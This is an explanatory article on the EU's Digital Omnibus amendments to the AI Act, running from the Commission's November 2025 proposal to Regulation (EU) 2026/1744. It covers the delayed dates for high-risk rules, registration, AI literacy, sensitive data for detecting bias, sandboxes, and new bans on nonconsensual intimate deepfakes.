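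The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. If the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it, the provider will in many cases report to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The AI Office has to pass the information to the authority in the provider's country.

In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, the law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission still listed the guidance as under preparation in its Omnibus proposal of November 2025, and it does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026. The delay does little immediate harm because of the postponement, but companies that want to prepare still have only the draft.

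### The whistleblower tool

Incident reports depend on a company admitting that its system caused harm. On 24 November 2025 the AI Office opened an online channel where people can report suspected breaches of the AI Act confidentially or anonymously, even before any harm has occurred. An employee of a model developer could, for example, report that the company had skipped a required risk assessment. The channel is less useful for the bank's data scientists, because a national authority, not the AI Office, would normally supervise their scoring tool.

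When the tool opened, the law did not yet fully protect whistleblowers who used it. The EU's Whistleblower Directive forbids employers to dismiss or otherwise punish staff for reporting certain breaches of EU law, but Article 87 of the AI Act extended it to breaches of the Act only from 2 August 2026. For the first eight months, an employee who reported a breach of the AI Act alone had to rely mainly on the tool's confidentiality. The directive could help earlier if the same conduct also broke rules it already covered, such as those on product safety or data protection. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 87.

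## The Digital Omnibus on AI and the reactions to it

The Commission's plan to amend the AI Act leaked about two weeks before publication. Agence Europe had analysed a version by 6 November 2025 (*127 organisations denounce “biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history”*). Accounts of the draft conflicted. The Financial Times reported a one-year "grace period" for the most advanced AI models, according to PYMNTS's *European Commission Considering Delaying Full Implementation of AI Act by a Year* (2025). CMS's *LEAKED* (2025) instead described an extra year for marking AI-generated content. CMS's account was probably right, since the published proposal also has a grace period for marking, though a shorter one.

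At first, the draft apparently did not postpone the high-risk rules. On 10 November, Table.Media's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) reported that there would be no "stop-the-clock" for the AI Act. By 18 November, when France and Germany publicly backed a one-year delay, the rules for Annex III systems were expected to apply from December 2027. The Commission seems to have settled on its most important change very late.

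In the week before publication, 127 civil society organisations and trade unions protested in an open letter, *The EU must uphold hard-won protections for digital human rights* (2025), which European Civic Forum and EDRi both published. They warned of "the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history" and asked the Commission to stop reopening the AI Act and other digital laws. They argued that companies and authorities needed guidance and tools instead. Smaller firms had asked for similar help that autumn, but guidance alone would not have given them the missing standards by August 2026.

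The Commission published the Digital Omnibus on AI, COM(2025) 836, on 19 November. Much of the letter's criticism concerns a companion proposal on data, privacy and cybersecurity rules.

Euronews reported that day that many members of Parliament on the left and in the centre had already announced their opposition. Hanane Taidi, who heads the TIC Council, an association of testing and certification companies, said that nobody could approve the bodies that assess certain high-risk systems until member states named their authorities. A later date helps only if governments use the extra time to do so. Joshua Franco of Amnesty International warned in November that the changes would leave people with even less protection from harmful AI systems.

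On 3 December the Commission defended the package before Parliament's internal market committee as targeted simplification that would not weaken fundamental rights. The Austrian Federal Economic Chamber (WKO)'s *AIG Newsletter 8 December 2025* (2025) reports that the members' reactions varied.

### The dates for high-risk systems

Under the Commission's proposal, the high-risk rules would start to apply after the Commission decided that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available, rather than on a fixed date. These measures could include harmonised standards, common specifications or the Commission's own guidelines. The rules would apply to Annex III systems six months after the decision and to Annex I systems twelve months after it. Even without a decision, they would apply by 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

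| Date of the Commission's decision | Annex III rules apply from | Annex I rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | 1 June 2027 | 1 December 2027 |
| 1 July 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 1 July 2028 |
| 1 September 2027, or no decision | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A decision on 1 July 2027 would not change the date for Annex III systems, because six months later is 1 January 2028, after the long-stop date. It would still bring the Annex I rules forward by a month. A decision on 1 September 2027 would change neither date.

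The Commission's reasoning was that companies should not have to comply before they had the means. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* called the movable deadline a "moving target", since even after the law had passed, companies would not know when the Commission might trigger it. A provider planning for December 2027 could have found itself with six months left. The trigger was also vague. Because the proposal listed standards as only one possible form of support, the Commission could have triggered the deadline on the basis of guidelines alone.

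Business groups agreed on a delay but not on how to set it. Their positions, which Niestadt summarised in March 2026, ranged widely:

- SMEunited, which represents small firms, wanted the dates tied to both standards and official guidance.
- The telecoms associations Connect Europe and GSMA wanted a full year after the standards were in place.
- CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, wanted the two long-stop dates as fixed deadlines.

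The EESC supported the link to standards in its opinion of 18 March 2026, but the Council had already chosen fixed dates on 13 March. Parliament did the same on 26 March, by 569 votes to 45 with 23 abstentions (Future of Life Institute, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*). The final law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, sets 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, whether or not the standards are ready.

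Companies can plan around those dates, but the people the rules protect may have to wait longer. If the standards had been ready by 1 December 2026, the movable date would have allowed the rules to protect job applicants and borrowers from June 2027. Now they will wait six months longer, even if the standards are ready by then. The postponement also means that some systems may never have to comply, because unchanged systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt. Under the original timetable, a hiring tool launched in early 2027 would have had to comply from the first day. Under the new one, a private company can keep using it unchanged after December 2027 without the high-risk rules ever applying.

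CADE had also raised the possibility that negotiations would run past 2 August 2026, which the EU avoided by six days. If they had run past that date, the original rules would have applied for a while, and authorities could have pursued infringements that the legislature later excused.

### Registering systems that providers judge not high-risk

A hiring program that only converts CVs into a common format is probably exempt from the high-risk rules. The Commission proposed that providers no longer have to register such systems in the public EU database. Providers would only have to keep a record of why they consider a system exempt, which authorities could request.

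The Commission argued that registration was a disproportionate burden for systems that pose no significant risk. That reasoning is circular, because registration exists partly so that others can check whether the provider classified the system correctly. The November letter said that providers could "unilaterally and secretly exempt themselves" without the public or the authorities knowing. This slightly overstates the case, since an authority that knew the system existed could still ask for the record.

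Connect Europe and GSMA welcomed the deletion, while the consumer organisation BEUC opposed it. The EU's data protection authorities, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, opposed it in a joint opinion on 20 January 2026. Civil society groups sent a second letter on this point alone in February, and the EESC also wanted providers to register such systems or notify an authority where necessary.

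The objectors largely got what they wanted. The final law keeps the registration but shortens the form. Providers no longer have to summarise their reasons or list the countries where they sell the system. Providers must still state which of the Act's exemptions they rely on, so an outsider can at least spot a doubtful claim and ask an authority to investigate.

### AI literacy

The Commission wanted to replace companies' duty to ensure AI literacy among their staff with a duty for itself and the member states to "encourage" companies to train people. It argued that a single rule did not suit every company and burdened small ones in particular. Deployers of high-risk systems would keep their separate training duties.

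BEUC, the data protection authorities and the Standing Committee of European Doctors objected. The Commission was right that the duty was vague, because the Act did not define a sufficient level of AI literacy and a small firm could hardly know when it had done enough. But that is a reason to explain the duty, and the remaining training duties would not have covered most workplace AI, which is not high-risk.

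The final law leaves the duty with companies but weakens it. They must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply. A company that offers a suitable course probably meets the requirement even if some employees learn little from it.

### Sensitive data for detecting bias

A developer may need to know applicants' ethnic origin to find out whether a hiring tool disadvantages some ethnic groups. EU data protection law generally forbids companies from processing this and other sensitive data, such as data on health or religion. The AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems if the processing was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

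The Commission proposed to extend the exception for using sensitive data to correct bias to deployers, and to all AI systems and models. It reasoned that systems outside the high-risk category can discriminate too. The proposal also relaxed the requirement that processing be strictly necessary. For high-risk systems it would only have to be "necessary", and in other cases "necessary and proportionate". Companies could still use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They would also still have to restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete it once they had corrected the bias.

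CCIA Europe welcomed the change. BEUC and the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl feared it would open up sensitive data too widely. The data protection authorities took a middle position in January 2026 and asked for strict limits. The doctors' committee wanted the strict necessity requirement restored.

The legislature accepted the wider scope and restored the stricter test. Outside the high-risk category, the bias must also be likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. This is a sensible compromise, since a company cannot correct discrimination it cannot measure. However, it relies on companies to judge strict necessity themselves initially, and the law does not oblige those outside the high-risk category to look for bias.

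### The smaller changes

The Commission wanted the AI Office to supervise AI systems that providers build on their own general-purpose models, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It argued that companies would deal with one regulator and that the office already had the expertise. It estimated that the work would need 53 full-time posts, 15 of which it could fill by moving existing staff.

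The Council wanted national authorities to keep control in sensitive areas. The final law therefore leaves them in charge of AI in critical infrastructure and the justice system, and of certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. It also extends the AI Office's remit to cases where different companies in the same group provide the model and the system. The office can inspect premises and impose fines.

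**Small mid-caps** are companies that have outgrown the EU definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise, with roughly 250 to 749 employees. The proposal gave them simpler technical documentation and the lower fine ceilings that apply to smaller firms. BEUC opposed the extension. The legislature mostly accepted it, but a small mid-cap that uses a prohibited AI practice still faces the higher ceiling.

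**Marking AI-generated content.** From 2 August 2026, providers of generative AI have to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text so that software can detect them. For systems already on the market by then, the Commission proposed a grace period until 2 February 2027. This was less generous than the leaked draft, as Slaughter and May's *AI Act changes* notes. CCIA Europe wanted six months more than the Commission proposed, while the parliamentary committees wanted only three months in total. The final law allowed four, so older systems have had to comply since 2 December 2026.

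**Sandboxes.** The Commission proposed an EU-level regulatory sandbox, run by the AI Office from 2028, for the systems the office supervises. The data protection authorities supported the idea but wanted a role in the sandbox. The final law allows the sandbox, gives smaller companies priority and provides for data protection authorities to take part where personal data is involved. It also gives member states until August 2027 to open their own sandboxes, a year later than the original deadline.

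Separately, in December 2025 the Commission asked for comments on draft rules for setting up sandboxes under the existing Act, as Uuk reported on the 15th. The Act requires these rules to set out who can take part, how companies apply and leave, and what terms they have to accept. Without common rules, a start-up might face quite different conditions in each country.

### The savings and the missing impact assessment

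Niestadt reports the Commission's estimate that the changes could save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. The proposal itself gives a range of €297.2 million to €433.2 million. Removing the literacy duty accounts for €222.75 million, more than half of the upper figure. The spread is due entirely to the new timeline, which accounts for €68 million to €204 million. Relief for small mid-caps contributes only €2.5 million.

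These figures are a weak argument for the package. The largest saving comes from no longer requiring companies to ensure that staff understand the AI they use, which is odd because the Commission had just named lack of skills as an obstacle to using AI. Most companies save money from a delay only while it lasts. The estimate covers administrative costs but leaves out the harm to people who lose a job or a loan because of a faulty system during the delay. The actual savings will probably be lower, since the legislature kept a literacy duty.

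The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment, the study that normally compares the options for a new EU law and their effects. It called the amendments "technical in nature" and said there were no policy options to compare meaningfully. It reasoned that the legislature had already made the political choices and that, in many cases, the analysis could build on the assessment for the original Act. It also expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the same systems would face the same requirements. It set out its reasons and its estimates of the savings in a staff working document.

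Critics could point to the Commission's own guidelines, which require an impact assessment for proposals expected to have a major impact, and whenever the Commission has a choice between options. In September 2025 Parliament had urged it to prepare one for every legislative proposal. The Commission conceded in the working document that several compliance costs could be higher than it had estimated for the original Act. That may justify relief, but it also makes the old assessment a poor substitute for a new one.

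The critics have the better case, because there were alternatives to assess. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead of a movable one, and a shorter registration form instead of none, and an assessment could have compared these options. The claim about fundamental rights is also hard to accept, since people lose protection while the rules are postponed, even if the requirements stay the same. Time pressure would have been a stronger defence, as the high-risk rules were less than nine months away and a full assessment might have taken much of that time. But that defence applies only to the dates, and the Commission could have proposed the postponement separately and assessed the permanent changes properly.

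### Regulation (EU) 2026/1744

Negotiators reached a provisional agreement in May 2026. By then the hardest question was whether products such as medical devices, toys, lifts and machinery should follow their own safety laws instead of the AI Act. The Commission's proposal had hardly touched this question, but industry groups had asked for this change in March to avoid overlapping duties. According to Euronews' *Imperfect AI omnibus arrives, all eyes turn to digital omnibus* (2026), some member states blamed Germany for not cooperating in time and thought the result had suffered.

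Machinery was the only product category removed from the main regime. The Commission must write the corresponding AI requirements into the EU's machinery rules so that they apply by 2 August 2028. For other products, the Commission may limit duties under the AI Act where product law already gives equal protection. The regulation also narrows the definition of a safety component, so that AI used only for convenience or better performance does not make a product high-risk unless a failure would endanger people.

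Parliament approved the text on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the Council followed on 29 June. The regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026.

It also contains two prohibitions that the Commission had not proposed. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. In March, the Council had called for both bans, and Parliament's committees had called for a ban on systems that generate intimate content without consent.

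The ban covers "nudification" apps, whose purpose is to undress people in photos. It also covers a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent this. A provider that has effective filters and responds to reported misuse can keep its generator on the market even if someone occasionally gets past the filters.

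Deployers break the law if they use any AI system to make such material. But the Act's definition of a deployer excludes purely personal use, so a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate is probably outside this ban. The victim would then have to rely on other law, including national criminal law.
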